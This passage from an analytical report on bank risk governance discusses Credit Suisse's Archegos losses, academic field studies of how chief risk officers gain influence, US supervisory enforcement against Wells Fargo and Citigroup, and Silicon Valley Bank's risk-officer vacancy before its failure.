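The analyst's department took the case to a new committee, co-chaired by the investment bank's own CRO. The bank had created the committee after losing $214 million on another client, Malachite, which had also exceeded its limits. The committee discussed Archegos that September but set no deadline for fixing the breaches. It did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021, when Archegos's positions at the bank totalled about $21 billion, four times those of the next-largest client on the same desk.

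This time the committee told staff to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to a margin that would rise with its positions, and to ask for $250 million if Archegos stalled. That was far less than the additional $3 billion that a technical team had calculated in February by applying the rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the unit had told the credit risk department about this figure. Archegos cancelled three calls about the new terms. Between 11 and 19 March it withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains, and both the business and the credit risk department approved the payments.

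The group CRO and the chief executive of the investment bank both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before the bank declared it in default. The board's papers had mentioned it once, in December, on page 47 of an appendix. Directors commissioned this investigation and had an interest in a finding that nobody had told them, but the bank's own minutes and papers support that finding.

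The escalation rules help explain the silence. Stress-test breaches above $125 million needed the signature of the investment bank's CRO, and only those above $1 billion had to go to the bank's chief credit officer. In 2020 Archegos's breaches fell between the two. The rules escalated breaches by size and did not guarantee that an old one would reach the top. In October 2020, internal auditors found 824 open breaches caused by market movements, with an average age of 100 days, and another 180 caused by new trades or changes in collateral, averaging 47 days. That many open breaches would make it hard for a risk officer to convince anyone that one of them was urgent. The auditors partly blamed the backlog on a lack of deadlines.

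The department was also short of experienced people. Of the 94 managing directors who worked in risk in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021.

Archegos brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2020, so the loss equalled more than 340 years of revenue at that rate. Another $3 billion of margin would have covered over half of it. If Archegos had refused to post it and taken its swaps to a competitor, as the business feared, the bank would have been even better off. But better margin terms might not have prevented every loss. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other brokers all adjusted their margins as positions changed, yet one of them, Nomura, reportedly lost about $2.9 billion.

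After the default, the bank began to introduce a rule that staff would report potential exposure breaches above $10 million to the executive board if they remained open after five days, and then to the board's risk committee. Under that rule, the directors would probably have heard about Archegos in the spring of 2020, almost a year before it failed. The chair of the risk committee would also hear about any appeal by a business head against a risk decision.

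### Whether risk appetite frameworks reduce risk

*Risk governance*, a study in Cranfield University's archive, compared American bank holding companies after regulators intervened to raise standards. Those whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed better financially and had lower tail risk. The study calls the association "profound" and concludes that it validates the frameworks.

An association isn't enough to support that conclusion. Boards that adopted these practices may also have had better managers, or may already have been leaving risky businesses. Regulators were also pressing banks for several other changes at the time, including changes to capital, and those could have reduced tail risk too. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a bank would gain by adopting a framework because a supervisor told it to.

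Banks also mean very different things by adopting a risk appetite framework. IACPM and PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), a survey by a trade association of credit portfolio managers and an accountancy firm, found that frameworks gave people across a bank a common understanding of different risks. But it found "markedly divergent" practice in how banks applied the frameworks and linked them to other management decisions. Credit Suisse would have met the criteria for adoption on most checklists.

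Practice has probably improved since then, at least at the largest American banks. A working group that included six of the country's eight globally important banks contributed to *Learnings From Risk Appetite’s Evolution and Ideas for the Path Forward*, an article from RMA, a trade association for risk managers. It describes a decade in which most banks wrote down their risk appetite and built the reporting to monitor it, and says they now increasingly treat the statement as something to revise as conditions change. The evidence is an informal survey of the banks. Frequent revision could also have drawbacks, since an appetite that the board adjusts whenever the bank approaches it does not really limit risk.

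Supervisors have tended to be less satisfied with banks' risk appetite frameworks. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported that few institutions had effective frameworks that both they and their supervisors could measure and act on. In its 2013 principles, the FSB noted that some boards only received a risk appetite statement that management had approved, and that directors who had to approve the statement themselves tended to understand it better. It advised supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors had done more than rubber-stamp the statement.

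Poor data has been harder to fix. In November 2023 the Basel Committee reported that only two of the 31 global banks it had assessed fully complied with its 2013 principles on collecting and reporting risk data. At Credit Suisse, risk committees were looking at figures four to six weeks old. The bank's potential exposure to Archegos, a client, rose from about $33 million to $721 million in three weeks, so a committee that read its papers carefully could still have seen a client barely over its limit.

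## How risk managers gain or lose influence inside a bank

A CRO can have direct access to the board, protection from dismissal and a full set of risk limits, and still change very little. To find out why, a few researchers have interviewed banks' risk staff and, where the banks allowed it, watched them work.

The longest of these field studies, *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011), covers seven banks. It draws on 75 interviews at two large banks between January 2001 and September 2005, and 53 at five others between June 2006 and June 2010. Mikes gave the two main banks the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and called the others Banks A to E. Goethebank lent her an office in its central risk department, so she could also sit in on informal meetings.

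### Measuring risk or imagining it

At Fraser Bank and Banks A, B and C, risk officers tried to quantify as many risks as possible and combine them into one total. They expressed the total as economic capital, an estimate of the loss that the bank has only a small chance of exceeding in a year.

Economic capital gave Fraser's risk staff some power over other people's pay, because bonuses there depended mainly on growth in economic profit, which is profit after a charge for economic capital. For example, if a business unit earns £100 million and has £500 million of economic capital, a 10% charge leaves an economic profit of £50 million. If the risk staff decide that the unit needs £700 million, its economic profit falls to £30 million, even though its loans and customers are the same.

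Fraser's economic capital team thought that some units were taking more risk than their history suggested, and proposed a new way of allocating capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, rejected the result. For two years its experts attacked the method as unusual and accused the team's head of pursuing a personal vendetta. He and his team eventually left the bank. His successor, a physicist from the unit that had opposed the method, brought the most powerful businesses into a steering group. The group settled on a method close to the industry average and approved it unanimously in November 2002.

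The compromise raised capital allocations across the bank, but Mikes suggests the fast-growing unit may still have received less than the risk staff wanted. The new team clearly had more influence than the old one, but it is less clear whether it measured that unit's risk any better.

Risk officers at Goethebank and Banks D and E also ran models, but they treated the results as rough signs of a trend. They relied more on judgement and on imagining what might go wrong, which Mikes calls "envisionment". In Goethebank's insurance business, risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on the numbers and 45 to 90 minutes on problems that nobody could quantify. The group's CRO had only about 30 staff, but he set the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. He considered a mistaken strategy a bigger danger than anything in the risk report.

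These habits gave the two risk departments different kinds of influence. Fraser's had a say over capital and bonuses, but the planning department kept control of the main strategic decisions. Goethebank's took part in discussions of strategy but could not get its numbers into the business plan. In 2002 its economic capital team saw that the insurance division's share portfolio was deteriorating, yet managers acted only after the damage showed in the accounts. The team's head then proposed using economic capital to monitor performance. The department that already monitored performance with accounting figures objected, and he withdrew the proposal and left.

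### Where the job stops

Mikes explains these disputes using "boundary-work," an idea from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who studied how scientists argue about what counts as science. Risk officers do something similar when they tell colleagues which problems are and aren't the risk officers' responsibility.

Bank C's CRO was good at choosing his responsibilities. He declined to take on operational risk because he thought a quality-management team would prevent errors better than a capital charge could. During the crisis he received a report at nine every morning on the nine largest positions that could cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. The report used prices that the bank had not yet independently checked, so some might be wrong, but the checked figures would have arrived months later. The report let him tell the board something nobody else could. By 2010 many people expected him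 to become chief executive.

Risk officers at Banks A and B defined their role more narrowly. Bank A's CRO dealt with lending whose losses he could estimate from recent history, and left scenarios of major change to the chief executive and the board. Both banks lost heavily in the crisis. Bank B's director of risk methodologies told Mikes that a risk expert in that post would not even have suggested the decisions that might have avoided the losses, "because it's not my job".

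That description of the post may have been accurate, but it was also convenient. If risk staff cover only the risks that past data can measure, and directors assume the staff have covered every risk, nobody examines the remaining ones.

### Two banks with the same formal powers

*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compared the risk groups of two British banks, Saxon and Anglo. Kingbridge Centre's *Gaining Influence* describes the work as a five-year study. Saxon's group did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialisms, even though the two groups had the same influence in theory.

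Mikes and colleagues attribute the difference to four skills, which they call trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. At the hypothetical bank with $3.8 billion of office loans, a risk manager starts by looking for a problem nobody has yet treated as a risk (trailblazing), and notices that many office tenants' leases end in the same year. She then designs a quarterly report on the loans that depend on those tenants (toolmaking), so that executives have to discuss the subject regularly. Saxon's group used quarterly risk reports in much the same way.

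She also asks the property lenders which tenants are likely to leave and builds their answers into the report (teamwork), but she keeps control of its design. Finally, she puts the results in words everyone can follow (translation). A warning that one loan could lose $90 million, or nine years of the income it earns, will probably get more attention than a change in the loan's estimated probability of default.

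Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills, and Anglo's in only some. According to the article, two can be enough in some organisations, depending on what the firm needs from its experts.

The risk manager's control over the report's design is probably the most important part for the bank's safety. The lenders know more about the tenants than she does, but they also want to make loans. If they choose the assumptions, she may end up with a popular report that hides the danger.

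The comparison of Saxon and Anglo is about influence and doesn't establish that Saxon lost less money. Persuasive risk managers can be wrong, and they can help a bank take more risk. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, count this as a benefit, because a firm that understands its risks can take on riskier projects. But taking more risk can also go badly, and some researchers accuse CROs of promoting derivatives before the crisis.

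### Earning a hearing

Even a good risk report is of little use if executives don't want to talk to the person who wrote it. In *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo (2013) studied how risk staff in Britain were trying to make executives more willing to talk to them after the crisis. Over 18 months they met more than 60 people, mostly senior risk managers, at 16 organisations, including banks, insurers and consultancies.

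One risk manager had a two-hour slot with the group's top executives every month but had cancelled the latest meeting because there was nothing important to raise, and wasting the executives' time would lose their trust. Another estimated that formal committees made up only a fifth of risk management and the rest was conversation and informal contact. At one bank, the CRO had no automatic right to join the committees that made the big decisions and had to show that having a CRO there would be useful.

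Power and colleagues describe two ways risk managers build authority. Some join business committees and become trusted advisers. Others train business staff to think about risk and spell out who is responsible for what. Personal relationships can last longer, but they take years to build and depend on a few individuals. A training programme reaches more people sooner, though its effect may fade unless the training continues.

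Getting close to the business also conflicts with the three lines of defence model, because supervisors want the second line to be clearly independent. Few of the practitioners the researchers met thought about the three lines in their pure form. Power and colleagues wrote that the model had become the norm without "any clear evidence" behind it. That is a fair criticism of how confidently regulators promote it, but HBOS, where many risk staff belonged to the lending divisions, is a reason to keep the separation.

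### Records that protect their authors

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was already worried about the growth of risk management before the crisis. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) distinguished between primary risk, such as a borrower failing to repay, and secondary risk, the danger to the reputation or finances of the people responsible for handling the primary risk. He argued that organisations were demanding so many auditable records that staff increasingly worked to protect themselves. He gave the example of university references, which had become so cautious that employers learned little from them and hired consultants to investigate candidates instead.

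In *The risk management of nothing*, published after the crisis, Power (2009) made a similar charge against firms' enterprise-wide risk systems. He complained that they followed the "logic of the audit trail" and did not deal with how firms' risks were connected. At worst, he thought, the security they offered was an illusion.

Power's argument fits HBOS, where Group Risk checked that lenders had followed procedure. It fits Lehman Brothers much less well, because Lehman's managers openly exceeded their limits to make money. Power also tends to neglect how records can help later investigations. Investigators at Credit Suisse could work out who had known about Archegos partly because committees had kept minutes.

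Power wanted organisations to blame people less and the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out badly. Britain took roughly the opposite approach in 2016 with its Senior Managers Regime.

### What employees think

Most of these accounts come from risk managers themselves. Sheedy and Griffin's *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (2014) instead surveyed employees at all levels of three large banks, two Australian and one North American. The survey received about 10,700 anonymous responses, with response rates between 21% and 41%. It aimed to measure risk culture, which the paper defines as employees' shared perception of how much priority the bank gives to managing risk.

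In more than 95% of the 113 business units examined, colleagues largely agreed about the culture, good or bad. Most of the variation was between units, even within the same bank and line of business. A CRO may therefore have plenty of influence over one lending team and almost none over another in the same bank. Senior staff also viewed the culture more favorably than junior staff did, which suggests that a CRO who talks mostly to executives will get a misleading impression.

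*Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2018) covered seven Australian and Canadian banks that looked well governed from outside. Employees typically rated the banks' risk structures as effective, except for pay. The part of the culture that most needed attention was "avoidance", the sense among staff that people ignore, play down or excuse policy breaches. Senior leaders typically did not know how common it was.

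Employees reported better behaviour where they also reported a good culture and effective structures. Sheedy and Griffin acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation, because they measured everything at the same time. People who are happy at work may also give favourable answers to every question.

The two research teams disagree about whether a bank can have too much risk management. Power and colleagues heard many complaints about "gold-plating", in which rules and controls become an end in themselves, and they argue that too much control can ruin a business just as too little can. Sheedy and Griffin doubt that this is a danger except just after a crisis, because shareholders gain from risk and push banks to take more of it. A senior risk officer at Bank D described a similar drift toward risk, telling Mikes that "What was a no-no two years ago suddenly becomes acceptable". But a bank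 can have too much paperwork and still fail to restrain risk-taking, as Credit Suisse did when it had more than 800 open breaches and kept doing business with Archegos.

### A veto or a voice

HBOS's first Group Risk Director said her role carried influence but no authority, and some practitioners still recommend that risk managers lead through influence rather than authority. The alternative is to give the CRO the authority to refuse a deal.

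Bank E came closest to this. It made loans of nearly $1 billion to fast-growing companies in emerging markets, and a single default could have destroyed it, so the risk department had to sign off on every deal. The deputy CRO told Mikes about refusing a loan to an American sugar company whose accounts looked excellent but whose business depended on subsidies. Colleagues grumbled about the refusal, and nobody offered congratulations when the subsidies later ended and the company failed.

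Even when a CRO is right to refuse a loan, the refusal usually looks like a mistake. Suppose a $500 million loan would earn the bank $50 million over five years if the borrower repaid and lose it $200 million if the borrower defaulted. The bank should refuse the loan if the chance of default is above 20%, the point at which the expected gain (80% of $50 million) and the expected loss (20% of $200 million) are both $40 million. If the chance is 25%, the CRO is right to refuse, but three times out of four the borrower would have repaid, and colleagues will say the CRO cost them $50 million. A CRO who can only advise, and so depends on a reputation for being right, will struggle to keep any influence after many such refusals. A CRO with a veto can still refuse these loans, but also needs protection from removal.

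One argument for a CRO who advises the business, rather than just approving or vetoing its proposals, is that some risks are never submitted for approval. Archegos became far more dangerous as share prices rose, and a mistaken strategy may consist of hundreds of loans that each look sensible. A CRO who hears about plans early can change them before anyone has promised money to a client, but one known mainly for saying no may hear about them last. At one bank Power and colleagues studied, the risk department could block new products, and the business resented this, partly because both sides were guessing about the risks and returns. A veto can also make lenders careless if they assume the risk department will catch any bad loan. One CRO told the researchers that appointing business staff as local "risk champions" carried a similar danger, because their colleagues might relax and leave the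 problem to them.

The field studies can't show which kind of CRO loses a bank less money. They cover few banks, and each bank chose whether to let the researchers in, so those with the worst problems may have stayed out. The banks are anonymous, so it is hard for anyone else to compare the interviews with published losses. Risk managers also have reason to present themselves well, and a deputy CRO is more likely to remember the sugar company than a good borrower the bank turned away.

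The interviews suggest that formal power and personal influence work best together. Bank E's chief credit officer could refuse a loan, but still held long meetings with the dealmakers to learn when each was likely to exaggerate. The officer also discussed which market trends to watch with senior dealmakers, so that they knew in advance when lending would tighten. Bank D's risk officers relied more on persuasion. They gained influence after the crisis, when capital was scarce, and expected to lose some of it in the next boom.

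A veto should therefore matter most in good times, when few people want to hear warnings, but only if someone is willing to use it. Credit Suisse's risk staff could have refused several of the requests that increased the bank's exposure to Archegos, but they approved them.

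## How supervisors force banks to repair weak risk management

When a bank's risk staff back down, as Credit Suisse's did over Archegos, the supervisor may have to step in. American supervisors usually begin with a private letter, but they can go as far as to stop a bank from growing or ban its executives from the industry.

### From a private finding to a public order

The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the manual its examiners follow, calls for the least intervention that will get a problem fixed. The bank normally gets a chance to correct the problem before the OCC takes each harsher step.

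| Measure | Usual trigger | Who decides | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | Practice that could do material financial harm, or a substantive breach of law | Examiners | No |
| Rating downgrade | Weaker finances or management | Examiners | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Bank fails to fix a finding in time | OCC officials, with the bank's board signing | No |
| Consent order | Unsafe practice, substantive breach of law, or breach of an earlier order | Senior OCC officials, with the board signing | Yes |
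| Fine | Often a breach of an order | Senior OCC officials | Yes |
| Limit on growth | Serious or long-lasting weakness, usually as part of an order | Senior OCC officials | Yes |
| Ban on an individual | Serious personal misconduct | The Comptroller, or a settlement | Yes |

Suppose examiners find that the hypothetical bank with a $4 billion limit on office loans has exceeded it for six months, and that losses on the loans could badly damage its capital. They would issue a finding. If the bank didn't fix the problem in time, the OCC would usually propose a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but a board that ignores it gives the OCC strong evidence for a formal order. The government can close a bank that wilfully violates an order.

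Directors usually consent to an order. If they haven't signed within 30 days, the OCC should file charges, which lead to a hearing before an administrative law judge and a decision by the Comptroller. The bank can then appeal to a federal court.

Ratings used to have more influence on whether supervisors escalated a case. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market prices, and give it an overall score. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023) set a presumption in favour of formal action if a bank had an overall score of 3, or if it had significant weaknesses in risk management, whatever its score. The 2026 manual contains neither presumption.

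The rule the OCC adopted in August makes it harder for examiners to issue findings about weak procedures. But under the new manual, if a large or complex bank has serious risk-management weaknesses that don't justify a finding, the OCC can use a private notice of deficiency to demand a repair plan under the safety standards that include appendix D. The proposal to exempt all but eight banks from appendix D would narrow this option, although general standards on internal controls would still apply.

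### The policy on persistent weaknesses

A bank can stay on the lower steps for years. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023. That May, the OCC (2023) announced a policy for large and complex banks with "persistent weaknesses", which could include any of the following:

- an overall or management rating of 3 or worse, or at least three poor assessments of risk management, for more than three years;
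- a failure to complete all the repairs required by a formal order in good time;
- several enforcement actions issued or still open within a three-year period.

The OCC would then presume that it should take increasingly severe action, such as limiting the bank's growth or dividends or requiring it to hold more capital. If the bank still did not improve, the OCC could require it to sell businesses or leave some markets.

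The OCC (2026) deleted this policy on 27 August, when it adopted the new rule on findings. In a separate release that day, the OCC (2026) explained that examiners should put financial risks ahead of paperwork, which is much the same reason it gave for its plan to exempt most banks from appendix D.

The OCC's legal powers have not changed, and its orders can still restrict a bank's growth or make it dispose of assets. But the OCC no longer presumes that it will increase the punishment for a bank that has delayed repairs for three years. It also now ends an order once a bank has met the essential requirements, even if minor ones remain. That seems reasonable if examiners can tell which requirements are essential, but a bank's managers will have an incentive to describe unfinished work as minor.

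### Wells Fargo's cap

In 2016 Wells Fargo admitted that employees trying to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Other abuses came to light, and on 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Fed blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. It said the company lacked an effective firm-wide risk framework, so serious compliance failures were not properly reported to the board. The Fed made every director sign the order, and Wells Fargo agreed to replace four of them that year.

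The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) gave the bank's board 60 days to produce a plan to improve its own performance. The directors had to explain how they would match the company's strategy to its capacity to manage risk, hold senior managers to account, and make pay reflect bad risk outcomes. They also had to ensure that the risk function had "the requisite stature, authority, and resources". Staff overseeing compliance and operational risk had to be independent of the businesses and report separately to the CRO and to the board or one of its committees. Management had to give the Fed a second plan, on testing and controls.

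Until the Fed was satisfied, Wells Fargo's average assets over any two consecutive quarters could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. If they averaged $1.97 trillion in one quarter, for example, they could average no more than $1.93 trillion in the next.

Wells Fargo executives expected to finish the work in about a year (Levitt, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*). The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first independent review of the repairs, but the bank did not submit the review that might free it from the cap until 2024. The bank caused part of the delay. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2020) reported that it had repeatedly sent the Fed materially incomplete plans despite consistent feedback. The bank and the Fed also spent months agreeing on what "adopt and implement" meant.

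The problems were also larger than the executives had realised. A branch manager looking into a customer's complaint opened a closet and found a pile of unopened deposit bags. They had piled up because the bank had no adequate system for making sure branches processed them quickly. Wells Fargo had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps. It hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls, and executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored it from 1 to 100. If the score was low, they had to redo some of the work.

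Levitt estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo roughly $36 billion in profits by early 2025, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main competitors and earned its usual margins. A similar calculation in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) gave only about $4 billion. Much of the later increase reflects how fast other banks grew during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* calculated that competitors' assets rose by 18.5% to 141.8% while the cap was in force. A bank with a damaged reputation might not have kept up with them even without the cap, so $36 billion is probably only a rough guide to the lost profits.

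Some customers also lost out. When the government began emergency lending to small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo at first said that it could arrange only $10 billion of loans before hitting the cap. The Fed relaxed the restriction, but the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, by which time the bank had arranged only about $120 million in loans.

The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on Wells Fargo's growth on 3 June 2025, after reviewing the outside assessments and doing its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quoted Fed governor Michael Barr, who credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. The rest of the order required a second outside review to test whether the improvements worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order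 on 5 March 2026.

### Citigroup's unfinished repairs

Citigroup's supervisors used fines and orders, but did not cap its assets. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank, the group's main bank, $400 million, and the OCC and the Fed ordered the group to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. Citibank also needed the OCC's approval for significant acquisitions. Butcher's *This could be good news for Citi people* quotes the OCC's finding that the bank lacked a risk management programme "commensurate with the bank’s size, complexity, and risk profile".

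By July 2024 the supervisors thought Citigroup had made too little progress, and they imposed almost $136 million in further fines (Bloomberg Law, *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance*, 2025). The OCC also amended its 2020 order to require Citibank to submit a process for reviewing the resources it was putting into the work. The slow progress appears to meet the second of the OCC's tests for persistent weaknesses, which was then in force, but the OCC did not cap the bank's growth.

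The OCC withdrew the amendment in December 2025, saying the bank's safety no longer required it, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*. The 2020 orders were still in force in October 2026. That month, PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Citigroup hoped to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and persuade them to lift the orders.

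Under the new manual, OCC examiners who check a bank's repairs must rely substantially on the bank's internal auditors if the audit function has a satisfactory rating. This avoids duplicate work, but a weak audit department with a good rating could help end an order too early.

According to Butcher, Reuters reported in November that Citigroup had underestimated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion. Banks use this figure, which gives riskier assets a larger weight, to work out how much capital they need. Citigroup said it had injected capital to restore the unit's buffers and that the unit had never fallen below the regulatory minimum. Six years of repairs should prevent errors in measuring risk, though one error doesn't prove that the repairs failed.

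Citigroup's fines in 2020 and 2024 total about $536 million, roughly 1.5% of the estimated cost of Wells Fargo's asset cap. Investors fear a cap more than a fine. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, whether the bank was under a secret cap, and she answered vaguely. Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it outright.

### Proceedings against risk officers and auditors

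Shareholders bear the cost of fines and caps on a bank. To penalize the people who ran it, American supervisors have to bring cases against them individually, and they have no equivalent of Britain's statements of responsibilities, which record who was responsible for what.

The OCC brought its most prominent cases of this kind over the Wells Fargo accounts. In January 2020 the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Michael Loughlin, its former CRO, settled for $1.25 million. Three other former executives fought the charges, and the Comptroller decided their cases in January 2025:

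- Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the branch business, received a $10 million fine and a ban.
- David Julian, the chief auditor, received a $7 million fine.
- Paul McLinko, an audit director who covered the branch business, received a $1.5 million fine.

They had the right to appeal to a federal court, so these decisions did not necessarily settle the matter.

Russ Anderson reported to the head of the business whose sales practices she had to challenge, much like the divisional risk staff at HBOS. The OCC held her responsible anyway, and also accused her of misleading its examiners. Her fine was roughly a hundred times the one Carlos Abarca paid in Britain, which gives risk officers who hear of it a strong reason to speak up. But the decision came more than eight years after the scandal became public, and a risk officer facing an angry boss may not give much weight to a penalty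 that could be years away.

### Effects on banks and on the risk officer's standing

Siddharth Vij, a University of Georgia finance professor who co-wrote a study of the Wells Fargo cap, said the bank had protected its household and small retail deposits and given up larger corporate and commercial ones (Muccigrosso, 2025, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*). Because of the cap, Wells Fargo lost deposits equal to 2.2% of all deposits in American banks, and many of them went to regional banks. Large corporate deposits often exceed the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and companies tend to withdraw them quickly when a bank looks weak. The cap may therefore have made some smaller banks more fragile while Wells Fargo fixed its own problems.

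The study shows how a bank adapts to a limit on its size, but not whether better risk management made Wells Fargo safer. That is hard to establish for any enforcement action because supervisors issue orders when a bank is in bad shape, and some banks would have recovered without one. A bank that cannot grow may also take less risk because it has less room for new business.

An asset cap probably gives a CRO a good deal of power while it is in force. Levitt estimated that the cap was costing Wells Fargo about $5 billion of profit a year, or some $430 million a month. A business head who delayed the last repair by a month would have cost the company that much, and would have struggled to defend the delay to the chief executive. The Fed had also put the risk function's authority into a legal order, so the CRO had a combination of financial and legal backing that few CROs have.

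But this power depends on the order, and a company under pressure to comply can treat its CRO mainly as the manager of a very large repair project. Wells Fargo's scores and thousands of new staff show how much work the bank did, but not whether its risk officers now win more arguments with the businesses. Citigroup also hired thousands of people for its repairs, and Butcher reports that many of its recent job cuts appear to have fallen on risk, compliance and related staff as the work nears its end. Some of those jobs were always temporary, but a bank could easily cut too many once examiners pay less attention.

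Wells Fargo is growing again. Its assets rose by $85.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, the fastest growth among the eight largest and most interconnected American banks, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. Its CRO may now have to slow down profitable businesses without citing an asset cap as the reason.

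## Silicon Valley Bank's vacant risk officer post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) of California failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw about 85% of its deposits in two days. It had gone without a CRO for much of the previous year, and the vacancy soon became one of the best-known facts about the failure. The vacancy was shorter than the "roughly a year" reported by Fortune (2023), and it began after the bank had bought most of the securities that ruined it.

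### How the bank built up its exposure

SVB took deposits mainly from technology and life-science start-ups and from the venture capital funds behind them. When investors put large sums into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, much of the money ended up at the bank. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

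The bank put much of this money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Its holdings of securities rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. Default was very unlikely, but long-dated securities lose value when interest rates rise.

SVB classified $98 billion of its securities as "held to maturity". Accounting rules let a bank carry such securities at cost and disclose any fall in their market value separately. But a bank that sells some of them generally has to revalue the rest at market prices. The classification therefore kept losses out of SVB's reported capital but made it hard for the bank to sell some of the securities.

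These securities had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would therefore have reduced their value by about 6%, or $5.6 billion of roughly $91 billion. The Fed raised its policy rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. During 2022, the unrecognised loss on the held-to-maturity securities grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion. SVB had $15.5 billion of equity, so recognising the loss would have left it with about $0.3 billion, before any tax effects.

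Uninsured deposits made up 94% of the total at SVB, compared with 41% at other large banks. SVB's customers therefore had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

### Eight months without a CRO

| Date | Events at the bank | Head of the risk function |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Securities grow by about $100 billion | CRO |
| January 2022 | Bank discusses with supervisors a plan to assume that deposits last longer | CRO |
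| February 2022 | Chief executive signals that he will replace the CRO | CRO |
| March 2022 | Bank starts removing its hedges against rising rates | CRO |
| April 2022 | Bank adopts the new deposit assumption | CRO, who leaves the post |
| July 2022 | Bank removes its last hedges and starts failing its own liquidity stress test | Committee of risk officers |
| October 2022 | Bank softens the assumptions in that test | Committee of risk officers |
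| December 2022 | Search for a CRO ends | New CRO |
| 8 to 10 March 2023 | Bank announces a $1.8 billion loss, depositors run, and regulators close it | New CRO |

Published figures for the length of the vacancy differ mainly because they count from or to different events. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* dates the vacancy from April 2022 to January 2023, when the bank announced its new CRO, Kim Olson. Counting from February 2022, when chief executive Greg Becker signalled that he would replace Laura Izurieta, gives ten months and may be where "roughly a year" comes from.

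*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, records that the CRO left in April and the search for a successor lasted until December. The company told shareholders that Izurieta gave up the post on 29 April but stayed until October to help with the handover. By either account, the bank had no CRO for about eight months.

Regulation YY requires a holding company of SVB's size to appoint a CRO with suitable experience. The 2018 law that loosened other standards did not change this requirement. But the regulation sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and does not require an acting CRO.

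On a literal reading of Regulation YY, SVB was in breach as soon as the post fell vacant. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors could have cited a violation. The supervisors consulted staff at the Fed's Board and decided against it because the bank was looking for someone suitable. Their patience is understandable, since a deadline might have led to a poor appointment, but they could have asked the bank to name one person to do the job in the meantime.

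While the post was vacant, a committee of senior risk officers ran the risk department. Many of them were new, and in August 2022 supervisors noted that they were "still completing baseline assessments". A committee can produce reports and monitor limits, but no single member has a clear duty to tell the directors that the chief executive is wrong.

The company told shareholders that the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021. The committee received reports that the bank was breaching its limits on economic value of equity, the long-term measure of interest-rate risk, but the Fed's reviewers found no evidence that anyone told the full board about the breaches. Management did not give the full board a substantive account of the year's deposit losses until November.

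### Whether the vacancy caused the failure

The bank took on most of its interest-rate exposure while it had a CRO. It had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the 2023 review. An internal chart shows that the bank exceeded those limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022.

The breaches had little effect because the board's risk appetite statement did not cover economic value of equity. It limited only how far the bank's interest income could fall over a year if rates gradually *dropped* by one percentage point. A bank full of long-dated securities could easily meet that limit. The danger was partly public because the 2021 annual report showed that economic value of equity would fall sharply if rates jumped. Bank Director, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that the bank left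 the measure out of its next report, filed weeks before it failed.

The risk function was also weak before the CRO left. In April 2020, supervisors wrote that it lacked authority, tools and resources. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator were more specific in a letter to the directors dated 31 May 2022, which became public after the failure. They had found that:

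- the risk committee had never met the CRO without other executives present, and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance;
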